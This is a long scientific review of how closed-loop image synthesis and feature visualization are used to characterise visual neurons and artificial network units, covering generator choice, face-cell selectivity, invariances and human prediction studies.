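The strength of the final responses is a more direct comparison. In V1 and V4, the final DeePSim pictures drove the sites harder. Among V4 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the DeePSim pictures reached 90 percent of the session's highest average response and the BigGAN pictures 78 percent. In PIT, both reached 82 percent. Selecting sessions where both succeeded favours a tie, but the difference in PIT was also not significant when Wang and Ponce required only one success. (BigGAN was slightly ahead in one of the two monkeys.)

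In V1, whether the method worked depended on the generator. An experimenter using only BigGAN might have concluded that these sites had no preferred pattern, although searches with DeePSim found an effective one every time.

In PIT, the final image depended on which image generator was used. At one site, the search with DeePSim began with shapeless textures and ended with a brown curved surface, while the search with BigGAN began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two final images drove the site about equally hard. Someone who saw only the BigGAN result might have called it a bird neuron, though nothing in the DeePSim result suggested birds.

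### One shared pattern or several unrelated ones

Wang and Ponce think the site responds to a curved edge, found in both pictures, that also forms the bird's neck. The rival explanation is *polysemanticity*, where one unit responds to several unrelated things, like the artificial unit for cats, foxes and car bodies. Each search might then have found a different one of the site's preferences.

To decide between these, Wang and Ponce used AlexNet, an image-recognition network with a layer that represents a picture as a 13 by 13 grid of patches. For each patch, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's features to the site's responses during a search. The best-fitting patches form what they call an attribution mask. They then averaged the weights over those patches and compared the results from the DeePSim and BigGAN searches.

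The median correlation was 0.13 for two searches on the same site and 0.004 for searches on different sites. Wang and Ponce describe this as a correlation between masks, but the procedure in their methods compares the weights. The correlation therefore measures how similar the features that predicted the firing were, not whether they lay in the same part of the picture.

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.13 is small. The weights from one search account for less than 2 percent of the variation in the weights from the other. Noise must lower the correlation, because the animal saw each picture only once, but there is no benchmark for how much. Two DeePSim searches on the same site would provide one. If their weights correlated at 0.15, 0.13 would be about as high as anyone could expect, whereas a correlation of 0.6 would mean that the two generators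 had mostly found different features.

The results were similar for the final pictures. On a scale based on another network's description of each picture, similarity averaged 0.414 for two pictures from the same session and 0.397 for two from different sessions, both with standard deviations of about 0.08. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random pair from the same session will be more alike than a random pair from different sessions only about 56 percent of the time.

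Even this small difference may not be due entirely to the individual sites. The 23,562 unmatched pairs (154 × 153) combine each session's DeePSim picture with the BigGAN picture from every other session, so they must include pairs that cross from V1 to PIT, or from one monkey to the other. Matched pairs always come from the same area, which could make them more alike whatever the site prefers. Comparing only sites in the same area of the same monkey would remove that problem.

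Wang and Ponce also fitted a model to each search and used it to make new pictures that exaggerate the important features. Similarity rose to 0.539 for matched pairs of these pictures, but it rose just as much for unmatched pairs, to 0.521. Their best evidence for a local shared feature comes from a separate comparison, in which the similarity between matched pictures was concentrated in small patches.

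The two searches tend to find something in common, but this is limited evidence against polysemanticity. Suppose every site had two unrelated preferences and each search settled on one of them at random. Half the pairs from the same site would match, so these pairs would still be more alike on average than pairs from different sites. Wang and Ponce found the same pattern in artificial networks, where two searches on one unit gave more similar pictures than searches on different units. Some artificial units do respond to unrelated things, so a neuron that passes this test might too.

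A direct test would be to cut the curved edge out of the bird picture and show it alone, paste it into pictures of other things, and erase it from both originals. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports a similar test with faces, in which researchers recombined parts of different faces, such as the eyes and the mouth, and measured how much each neuron's response depended on each part. Most neurons depended mainly on a single part, and the way parts combined explained very little. This supports the local-feature reading more strongly than the paired searches do, because the experimenters changed the parts separately. But the experiment compared only faces, and a neuron that depends on the eyes in a face could still have an unrelated preference among other objects.

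### Timing, artificial units and the generators themselves

In PIT, DeePSim and BigGAN pictures tied on average response, but DeePSim pictures evoked the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and BigGAN pictures did from 110 milliseconds onward. If Wang and Ponce had scored these same pictures on only the early or late part of the response, the winner would have depended on which part they chose. In V4, DeePSim pictures evoked the stronger response until 110 milliseconds, and the two were similar after that.

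Response timing also complicates the question of whether the two pictures share a feature. Across 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the more similar the two final pictures were, the less the time courses of the responses to them tended to differ (a correlation of −0.29). The difference in average firing rate did not predict how similar the pictures were. A site might respond first to a local pattern and a little later to something about the object, and each generator might supply more of one than the other. Wang and Ponce allow for this possibility by accepting that a neuron may respond to unrelated things in some time windows.

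When Wang and Ponce ran the paired searches on artificial units, DeePSim's images drove the units harder in every layer. The gap was smaller in the last layer, where each unit stands for a category of object. They conclude that current networks lack a flexibility that PIT has.

The contrast may be partly due to noisy neurons and short sessions. DeePSim can make a wider range of pictures, so it should usually do better in a long enough search on a noiseless unit. DeePSim searches needed about 10 rounds to make most of their gains in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in PIT, while BigGAN searches needed about 18 in PIT. If noise and lack of time hold DeePSim back most in PIT, they could produce a tie there even if neurons there have no special preference for objects. Adding realistic noise to the artificial units and stopping their searches equally early would show how much of the contrast remains.

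Wang and Ponce consider whether DeePSim is simply easier to steer. If it were, they argue, it should have outperformed BigGAN in every brain area, and it didn't. That rules out a constant advantage but not one that varies from area to area. V1 receptive fields are small, so a search there has to adjust a small patch of the picture, and a generator that mostly changes whole objects may be bad at that. BigGAN's failures in V1 could therefore come from its coarse control over detail rather than from the neurons preferring texture.

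The generators also differ in architecture, in what they were trained to do and in how they represent features. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate which of these differences matters, and suggest varying them one at a time. Training the same architecture twice, once on photographs of objects and once on photographs of surfaces, would compare objects with textures more fairly. The existing results show that the set of images matters a great deal, but not which of its properties is responsible.

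### Whether face cells are specific to faces

A label such as "face cell" comes from a comparison, so it depends on what the experimenter compares faces with. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, use a common index,

(r_face − r_other) / (r_face + r_other),

where each r is an average response above the neuron's background rate. They count a neuron as a face neuron if its index is above 0.5, which ordinarily means that faces drive it more than three times as hard as other objects do. Imagine a neuron that fires 40 spikes per second above background for faces and 10 for an assortment of chairs, cars and books. Its index is 0.6. If the experimenter had used clocks and round fruit, which tend to drive face neurons moderately, the second figure might have been 20 and the index 0.33. The same neuron would have lost its label.

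Real face patches easily pass the usual comparison. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports average indices of 0.63 and 0.64 for one face patch in two monkeys. An index of 0.63 means a response 4.4 times as strong.

The preference also holds for pictures of whole scenes, not just isolated objects. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* describes recordings from face patches in four monkeys that saw 700 photographs of varied scenes, most without a prominent face. In all four, the recording sites responded most, on average, to the pictures with prominent faces. Responses to pictures with and without faces differed by an average of 1.5 to 3.7 times their spread, compared with 0.15 times for sites in V1 of a fifth monkey.

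None of this tells us whether the cells use features that only faces have. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) showed monkeys hundreds of non-face objects and recorded from neurons in and around the face patches. The neurons responded to these objects in a graded way, and the pattern of each neuron's responses predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties could not explain this relationship. Responses to objects also revealed aspects of the neurons' tuning that responses to faces did not.

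If a neuron responded to features found only in faces, we should learn little about its response to faces from its responses to chairs and teapots. Vinken and colleagues' result therefore suggests that face cells respond to some general property of objects that faces happen to have a lot of.

Shi and colleagues accept this for the first part of the response, before the face axis reverses. Until then, the face axis matches the object axis, which tends to point towards the region of their image space that contains faces. After the reversal, the cells begin to respond to details that distinguish one face from another. Shi and colleagues note that Vinken's group did not analyse how tuning changes over time.

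Shi and colleagues checked whether an axis fitted to faces might predict responses to objects badly just because the two kinds of picture are so different. They applied their method to artificial units built to have a single axis. For those units, the axes fitted to faces and objects agreed, so the method can find a common axis when there is one.

In their study, pictures of animal bodies without faces drove the cells harder than some faces did, but did not trigger this change of code. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered it even though they drove the cells rather weakly. How hard an image drives a face cell is therefore a poor guide to whether the cell goes on to process it as a face.

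The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, commenting on the study in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, thinks that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning as a fixed response. The tuning function would then have to include time, as f(I, t). Shi and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent changes of code in neurons outside the face patches, for the images those neurons prefer. Such changes may therefore be common in this part of the brain rather than unique to face cells.

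Bardon and colleagues searched for pictures that drive face neurons hard without being faces. In *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, Bardon illustrates the difference between responding to a category and responding to appearance with an imaginary "tennis neuron" that responds to a category. If a neuron responded to both a tennis ball and a racket, its responses would be hard to explain by appearance because the two look nothing alike, whereas appearance would easily explain responses to a tennis ball and a lemon.

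Closed-loop searches produced pictures that drove face neurons as hard as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 64 spikes per second above background for the final pictures, 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. The researchers then asked people to judge 39 pictures evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that preferred other objects.

| Pictures | People who saw a face | Average rating from 1 (not a face) to 5 (most face-like) |
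|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row shows that people recognised most faces in the generator's style, so its inability to make realistic pictures doesn't alone explain the low ratings. Other tasks gave similar results. When "face" was one of five categories, people chose it for 44 percent of the pictures evolved for face neurons, 27 percent of those evolved for other neurons and 97 percent of face photographs. When Bardon and colleagues asked them to click on the mouth, they agreed much less about where it was than they did for real faces.

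The label "face" works fairly well for ordinary photographs. Face neurons fired more for pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44, and the relationship between face selectivity and these ratings held even among photographs of other objects. It did not hold for the evolved pictures, which people rated low even though they produced some of the highest firing rates. An experimenter who used only photographs would have had good reason to apply the label to these neurons, but would have been wrong about what was driving them.

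Bardon and colleagues point out that they recorded from monkeys but asked humans what the pictures looked like. A monkey might see a face where people don't. They also note that information about categories may lie in the combined activity of many neurons, which a search on one site would not reveal.

Their definition of a category neuron is also very strict, because the neuron must respond only to members of the category. A smoke alarm is still a useful sign of smoke even though steam can set it off. Similarly, later areas could use a neuron's firing as a sign that a face is present, even if a search can construct a picture without a face that makes it fire. The evolved pictures are strong evidence that "face" is a poor summary of the neuron's tuning function, but they don't settle whether later areas use its firing this way.

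Shi and colleagues' method could take this further without asking people anything, because it can score the change of code for a single picture. Human and monkey faces triggered the change reliably, dog faces did so variably, and objects that look like faces had weaker effects. If Bardon and colleagues' evolved pictures failed to trigger it, that would suggest face cells can fire as hard as they do for a face without going on to process the picture as a face.

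## Whether an invariance belongs to the unit or to the images tested

Two searches on the same neuron can find different features if they draw on different images. Searches for invariances can differ for the same reason, with the added difficulty that every unit has an enormous number of invariances.

### Why invariances are easy to find

The inputs that produce the same response from a unit form a level set, which usually has d − 1 dimensions in a d-dimensional space. Even a linear unit's response therefore stays the same along almost every independent direction. If a unit is linear in DeePSim's 4,096-dimensional codes, its response varies along one axis and does not change along the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it.

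Even a change picked at random typically alters the response by only 1/√d as much as an equally large change along the axis, which is 1/64 here. An experimenter who tried random directions would conclude that the unit is invariant to nearly everything, although its only distinctive property is having one axis in a large space.

The same is largely true of nonlinear units, because a smooth function is approximately linear over small changes. Any two properties that affect a unit are enough to produce an invariance. Suppose the response rises by 3 spikes per second when an object gets one step redder, and by 2 when it gets one step larger. Making the object two steps redder and three steps smaller leaves the response unchanged, because the two effects cancel. This counts as an invariance by the definition, even though the unit is sensitive to both colour and size. In their study of level sets,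 Wang and Ponce suggest that many of the invariances they found arise in a similar way, because when a unit responds to several features, one can make up for the loss of another.

So an invariance is informative only if it passes some further checks. The visible change should be large compared with other changes that reduce the unit's response by the same amount. When the experimenter makes each component of the change separately, the response should stay the same, which rules out components whose effects cancel each other. The invariance should also hold in other image spaces, such as photographs as well as generated pictures. Finally, some units should lack it, since we can't learn anything about a particular unit from a change that leaves every unit's response the same.

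### Contours around a peak

On a two-dimensional map, a level set is a curve, so we can see all of it. Wang and Ponce analysed 90 maps from V1, V4 and PIT, each covering half a sphere of latent codes around the endpoint of a closed-loop search. They smoothed each map and drew contours at 21 levels between its lowest and highest response. Then they counted the pieces of each contour and noted whether each piece was a closed loop or ran off the edge of the map.

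Near the top of a map, the contour was usually a single loop. Lower down, it broke up or reached the edge. The contour tended to remain a single loop much further down in PIT than in V1, where many maps had several bumps high up. The rank correlation between an area's stage and the lowest height at which the contour was a single loop was −0.57.

One PIT site had an easily named invariance. The search there ended on a round, reddish-pink object. Along the contour at 80 percent of the maximum, the images kept roughly the same round shape while their colour went through every hue. The site also responded strongly, though less so, to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. Wang and Ponce conclude that the site was relatively insensitive to an object's colour.

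The equal responses along the contour are not evidence that the unit is invariant, because the contour was drawn to join points of equal response. The evidence is that the pictures along it differed mainly in hue. The photographs help because they come from a different image space, but an apple and a piece of toast differ in more than colour. Recolouring a single photograph would be a cleaner test, especially if it changed the responses of neighbouring sites.

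Many other contours, in all three areas, involved changes that Wang and Ponce could not easily describe. They suspect that changes with names, such as rotation, are a small fraction of a unit's invariances. The dimension argument gives a reason to expect this, since a level set is defined only by equal response, and the changes along it need not be ones people have words for.

The loops result largely from how the maps were built. Contours near any smooth, isolated peak are small closed loops, so a map centred on a peak will almost certainly contain some. A linear unit would produce perfect circles on this hemisphere. The response falls whichever way the picture moves from the centre, so the unit is sensitive to both of the map's directions, and a closed loop does not show that it is indifferent to them.

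The edge of the map also affects the result, because a contour that runs off it counts as a line even if it would have closed a little further out. A broadly tuned site will therefore produce more lines than a narrowly tuned one, so the difference between V1 and PIT may largely repeat the earlier finding that tuning gets narrower along the pathway. Noise could add to the difference by creating false bumps on the flatter V1 maps, although Wang and Ponce smoothed noisier maps more heavily. The maps also covered only the directions in which the codes had varied most during the search, so a property that hardly changed then would hardly appear on the map, however little the site's response depended on it.

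### Separate peaks in artificial units

Wang and Ponce could search all 4,096 dimensions with artificial units. They took 60 units from each of six layers of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deceptive changes, and found a peak image for each unit. They then ran local searches from the peak for the most similar and the most different images on a level set, and global searches from a random code for the most different images. With 11 response levels, 40 repetitions and two baseline conditions, this came to 792,000 searches.

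Wang and Ponce reasoned that if a level set were connected, a search starting at the peak should be able to get as far away as a search starting anywhere else. In every layer, however, the global searches, which started elsewhere, ended further from the peak image. On average they got 1.53 and 1.62 times as far in two blocks of a middle layer, and the ratio was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have separate peaks with no ridge connecting them, and that these peaks are more isolated in higher layers.

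This depends on the assumption that a local search can reach every part of a connected level set. A search that got stuck would also produce a ratio above 1. Running the searches on a made-up unit with a connected level set would show how often they get stuck. An even better test would be to take two distant images with the same response and try to build a path between them along which the response never changes.

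Wang and Ponce also compared the two kinds of local search. In the network's second-to-last layer, the most different image at a given response was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak image as the most similar one. The ratio was much larger in middle layers.

This comparison is a good way to judge whether an invariance is informative, because it uses changes that lower the unit's response by the same amount. If the ratio were 1, every change of a given visible size would lower the response equally, and there would be no reason to single out any of them. By this measure, units in middle layers have real invariances near their peaks, while those near the end of the network have much weaker ones. That is rather surprising for a network trained to recognise objects despite changes in their appearance. But the result applies only close to each peak, and a late unit may tolerate changes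 partly by having many peaks.

### Searching for the flattest directions

Some researchers search for such invariances directly. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, developed tools for units whose response is a quadratic function of the image:

y(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c.

Here f contains the weights of a linear unit, c is a constant, and the matrix H adds the effects of pairs of pixels. If all images have the same length R, the best image x⁺ lies on a sphere, and the question is how quickly the response falls as the image moves away from it along the sphere. For a direction w of length 1, at right angles to x⁺, the curvature of the response at the peak is

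wᵀHw − (x⁺ᵀHx⁺ + fᵀx⁺) / R².

Only the first term depends on the direction, so the flattest directions are those with the largest wᵀHw. For a linear unit, H is zero and the curvature is the same in every direction, so no invariance stands out at its peak on the sphere, even though the unit has a level set with d − 1 dimensions in the full space.

A *complex cell* in V1, by contrast, responds to stripes of a particular orientation and width whatever their phase, meaning where the light and dark stripes fall, whereas a *simple cell* requires a particular phase. A standard model of a complex cell is y = a² + b², where a and b measure how well the image matches two striped patterns that are a quarter of a cycle apart. At an image that matches the first pattern, the curvature is 0 in the direction of the second and −2 in every other direction. Phase is therefore the only thing that can change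 without lowering the response.

Berkes and Wiskott's project page, *Analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, lists optimal stimuli and invariances as two particularly useful descriptions of a quadratic unit. They found that a single unit usually has several directions in which its response hardly changes. For one model unit, they interpreted the first five as changes in phase, rotation, position, curvature and size. But the method describes a unit's response only near its peak, and real units may not be quadratic.

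### Making a set of images as varied as possible

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that repeating a peak search from different starting points can miss an invariance. They simulated a complex cell that adds up simple cells with slightly uneven weights. Its response stayed above 80 percent of the maximum at every phase but was highest at one. Four of six searches ended on the image at that phase, so a peak search would have made this cell look like a simple cell.

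They therefore optimised a whole set of images at once. Leaving out a term that keeps the images natural-looking, their method maximises

Σ f(Iᵢ) + λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where d is the difference between two images, measured by the activity they evoke in the layer before the unit's own. The method uses the smallest difference between any two images because a large average is possible with just two tight clusters. Raising λ makes the images more varied, and Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90 percent of the maximum.

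In one early layer of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, this at least doubled the smallest difference within a set, and for some units increased it a hundredfold. The largest increases are probably due as much to the similarity of the images from ordinary searches as to this method. More importantly, all 256 units in the layer allowed more variety than units in a network with the same architecture but random weights. The random units have level sets with just as many dimensions, so dimension alone can't explain the difference, and training must have produced it.

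Cadena and colleagues then tested what kind of invariance the units had. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position and orientation of its lines. For such units, the researchers could make a large texture from which almost any crop drove the unit well. Another unit responded to a circular shape only in a fixed place, but the shape's colour and size could vary. Crops from a texture did not drive units of this kind well, but averages of two effective images did. ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs and classified them about as accurately, had almost no units of the texture kind in its corresponding layers. An invariance found in one network therefore need not appear in another network trained on the same task.

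### A two-part invariance in mouse neurons

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues applied this approach to living neurons through digital twins. For each neuron, they made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping the twin's predicted response to each image at or above 85 percent of the response to the peak image. They measured the variety of each set on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Mouse V1 neurons were spread continuously along the scale.

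Many neurons had an invariance that neither classic type has. One part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any crop from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*.

When the mice saw the varied images, 500 neurons responded on average at 75 percent of the level for their peak images, somewhat below the predicted 85 percent. So "invariance" here allows the loss of a quarter of the response. But the kind of change mattered. Random alterations of the peak image drove the neurons much less well than the varied images did. So did pieces of photographs, which evoked only 63 percent as much activity as the varied images even though they were closer to the peak image.

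Mice have poor eyesight, so the varied images might have looked the same to them. To check, the researchers used the activity of the surrounding V1 population on single trials to tell two of a neuron's images apart. For the typical neuron, they succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. V1 therefore held information that distinguished the images, even though the target neuron responded strongly to both.

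They also tested the two-part description. Images that kept the fixed part and filled the rest with crops from the neuron's texture evoked 86 percent as much activity as the original varied images. When crops filled the whole receptive field, the figure was only 31 percent. Blanking out the fixed part of the peak image reduced the response to 74 percent, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33 percent. The texture in the variable part also mattered, since substituting another neuron's texture reduced the response to 74 percent.

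These experiments come closest to passing all the checks. The animal can see the change, the researchers altered the two parts separately, and some neurons lack the invariance. The researchers also got similar images when they changed the starting images, the network architecture, the search method and the measure of difference.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. The researchers ran 41 million pieces of photographs through the twins, and only 0.006 percent reached 85 percent of the peak response. These few resembled the synthetic images but were less varied, and only 37 percent of neurons had more than 20 of them. So the invariance occurs in natural scenes, but the synthetic images show more of it than a neuron would ordinarily encounter.

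Evidence also comes from a mouse whose V1 connections other researchers had mapped by electron microscopy. Neurons that received a connection had more varied sets than the neurons that sent it. The average increase was 0.16 on the scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This would be expected if neurons build up invariance by combining inputs, but the difference is small and comes from only 19 sending neurons.

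Ding and colleagues add that constant response strength may be the wrong definition of invariance for later areas. A neuron might fire 40 spikes per second for a large face, 20 for a large hand, 20 for a small face and 10 for a small hand. Because its response to each object halves with size, a search for level sets would classify it as sensitive to size. The search would also group the small face with the large hand, which both evoke 20 spikes per second. But the neuron fires more for the face than for the hand at both sizes, and this stable order of preference is the kind of tolerance that researchers often report in the inferotemporal cortex.

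### How the measure of difference shapes the answer

A set of 20 images leaves gaps. In *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues instead trained a small network to produce a continuous family of images that all drive a model neuron strongly. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) used these families to compare neurons. They shifted, rotated, resized or skewed one neuron's whole family together to drive a second neuron as hard as possible. If all the transformed images drive the second neuron strongly, it shares the first neuron's invariance.

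A simple cell's images drive a complex cell, but most of a complex cell's images fail to drive a simple cell, so the contrast between units is part of what the method measures. In a model of macaque V1, the method found groups of neurons that included simple and complex cells but also other types. Cadena and colleagues had found only those two types in their V1 model and inferred that V1 neurons probably have no other major invariances. That inference now looks premature. However, each family of images in the 2025 study is a closed loop controlled by a single number, so the method can only partly describe a neuron that tolerates several independent changes.

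A more basic choice is what counts as a different image. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, varied this choice while keeping the units the same. They searched for images as far as possible from a reference image at one stage of a network, while preserving the response of a unit at a later stage. They applied this search to 77 units in the last layer of ResNet-50, each of which stands for a category such as "cup".

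When difference was measured in pixels, the images changed mostly in brightness and contrast. When it was measured in a middle layer, texture and colour changed, and in a deep layer the changes included viewpoint and the number of objects. A classifier that identified which measure had produced each image was over 80 percent accurate for a network trained to resist deceptive changes and almost perfect for a standard one, compared with 33 percent by chance.

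So a researcher could report that the cup unit is invariant to contrast, texture or viewpoint, depending on the measure used, and each report would describe real images that the unit responds to. The claim of invariance is also fairly loose here, because the images made with the pixel measure lowered the response by 34 percent on average. Tausani and colleagues call this drop minor, but it is larger than the loss Ding and colleagues found in living neurons.

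Changing the measure made much less difference in the mouse study, where sets based on pixels were similar to sets based on the responses of the neural population. This may be because a V1 neuron responds to a small patch, so the images that drive it can vary less, while a unit for cups can respond to a whole scene in many forms.

### Images that only a model treats as the same

An invariance can also belong to the model rather than the brain. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with *model metamers*, different images that evoke nearly the same activity throughout one stage of a network. They started from noise and adjusted it until the activity at that stage matched the activity for a photograph. They kept the resulting image only if the match was far closer than between random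 pairs of photographs and the network put it in the same category as the original photograph.

People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard vision networks well, but their accuracy fell towards chance for the latest stages, where many images looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results. Training networks to resist changes designed to fool them made their metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs.

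These results apply to single units because matching a whole stage is harder than matching one unit. An image that leaves every unit at a stage nearly unchanged must lie close to the level set of each of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so matching 1,000 category units still leaves about 149,500 directions free. This dimension argument explains why such images can exist, but not why the free directions lead to noise that people can't recognise.

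Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, and did best on the ones that people also recognised. Feather and colleagues take this as evidence that many invariances are specific to one network. People might also have invariances of their own, but this method couldn't find them because it requires access to all the activity at a stage. The researchers reply that changes to training and architecture made the networks' invariances less specific to each network, so a recognition system need not have so many invariances of its own.

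A failure on this test shows only that a whole stage of the network keeps too little of the information people use for recognition. The brain may still have neurons like the network's units. A neuron may fire equally for a dog and for some patch of noise without the animal confusing them, because other neurons respond differently to the two.

The experiment by Feather and colleagues shows that predicting brain responses well is a poor guarantee that a model shares the brain's invariances. Three of the first five networks they tested were among the top four on a standard ranking of how well models predict responses in the visual brain. Across 26 networks, how well a network predicted these responses had no statistically reliable relationship with how recognisable its metamers were. A digital twin can likewise predict responses to photographs well and still have invariances that the neuron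 it models lacks.

Showing the twin's images to the animal, as Ding and colleagues did, exposes this error because the neuron will respond less than predicted. It can't expose the opposite error, where the twin is sensitive to a change that the neuron tolerates, because the search will avoid that change and nobody will test it.

A search guided by the neuron's own responses would reduce both risks. Tausani and colleagues designed their method to work without gradients for this reason, and in simulations it still found similar images when they used only a small sample of the units that measure difference. They have not yet tried it on living neurons, where noisy responses and short recording sessions will make it harder to tell a constant response from one that changes slightly.

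## Whether peak images predict responses to ordinary images

Artificial units are much easier to test than living neurons, because a researcher can run any image through the network and read off the response. To test how much a peak image explains, the researcher can show it to someone and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. If the image shows what the unit responds to, they should predict better with it than without it. They should also do better than someone who has seen only the unit's top-ranked photographs, since otherwise there would be little reason to search for a peak image.

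### Choosing between two photographs

Researchers had been making peak images of artificial units for over a decade before Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested, on units in the middle of a network, whether such images predict responses to ordinary ones. Their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each unit they tested repeats one small calculation at every position in the picture, and its response is the average of the results.

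In each trial, the participant saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the search method of Olah and colleagues. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one with an extremely high response and one with an extremely low one, and the participant had to pick the one with the high response. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

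The ten people in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they were right close to 50 percent of the time. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster on trials they got right. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91 percent with photographs but only 72 percent with synthetic images.

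Publications often show just one peak image for a unit, with no weakly activating images for contrast. Under those conditions, people scored 64 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing units that looked particularly easy to interpret made a significant difference.

The peak images did help, but less than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. One could object that the photographs had an unfair advantage because participants were predicting responses to other photographs. They reply that people who study these networks mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. That seems right, but a participant can also score well without knowing what causes the response, because things that usually appear together, like the cow and the grass, will tend to appear together in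 the new photographs too.

### Covering part of a photograph

If Olah and colleagues are right that optimisation isolates causes, peak images should be most useful for answering questions about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

Each trial used a photograph that activated the unit strongly. The researchers made two copies and covered a 90 by 90 pixel square in each with a plain colour. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's response most in one copy, and where it left the response highest in the other. The participant had to pick the copy with the higher response. There were five groups of 50 people, and each group saw a different kind of reference image.

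| Reference images | Accuracy in choosing between two photographs (first experiment) | Accuracy in choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic peak images | 82% | 67% |
| Top-ranked photographs | 92% | 67% |
| A mixture of both | Not tested | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | Not tested | 66% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

People reached 60 percent without reference images because some guesses are more likely to be right than others. Always picking the copy that shows more of the main object is right 63 percent of the time. People who saw the synthetic images did only four percentage points better than this rule, which uses no information about the unit.

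Carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' results. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored 69 percent with synthetic images and 73 percent with photographs. Participants who saw photographs also agreed with one another more than those who saw synthetic images did (0.33 against 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This is fairly strong evidence that people don't learn more about what causes a unit to respond from peak images than from photographs. It doesn't show that they learn much from photographs. The test was also rather crude, since a square large enough to hide a dog's eye may hide much of its face, and accuracy varied a lot between units. The synthetic images may have isolated the right features without people recognising them, but an explanation fails if people can't use it to predict anything.

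### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used one network from the mid-2010s. Later networks might be easier to understand, because a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

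None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for all nine. Photographs led to higher accuracy than synthetic images in every network for which the researchers compared the two. A network trained to resist small deceptive changes produced more helpful peak images than its standard counterpart, but photographs still helped far more.

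Researchers had developed the search method mostly on GoogLeNet, so it may work badly on other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of search steps and the variety of the images for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice. A poor fit between method and network might explain some of the poor results with synthetic images, but it can't explain why larger networks were no easier to interpret from photographs, which don't require a search.

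For two of the networks, they then made the task harder by using new photographs that produced less extreme responses. At the first step, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99 percent of photographs do, but accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this test was unfair because a unit might respond to one feature at the very top of its range and another slightly lower down. They think this unlikely because the distribution of responses has a single hump and tapers off smoothly. That isn't conclusive, since two features with overlapping response ranges could also produce a smooth distribution. If a unit does respond to different features at different levels, that is another reason not to rely on its peak image. Either way, the peak images were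 of little use for predicting responses that were below the maximum but still unusually strong.

### Comparing activity layer by layer

People may do badly with peak images because the images are hard to read. The network may also process them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for this, based on a network they had rigged. They added a small classifier that could tell photographs from synthetic images 99.5 percent of the time, and used it to switch a unit between two behaviours. The unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its peak image showed a doughnut. The check looks for a similar difference in how unmodified networks process the two kinds of image.

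It uses the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as cats. The researchers run the peak image for the cat unit through the network, along with photographs of cats. At each layer, they calculate the rank correlation between the activity evoked by the peak image and by a cat photograph. Call this s_peak. They also calculate the correlation for two photographs of the same class, s_same, and for two photographs of different classes, s_diff. The score for the layer is

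(s_peak − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means the peak image is as similar to cat photographs as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

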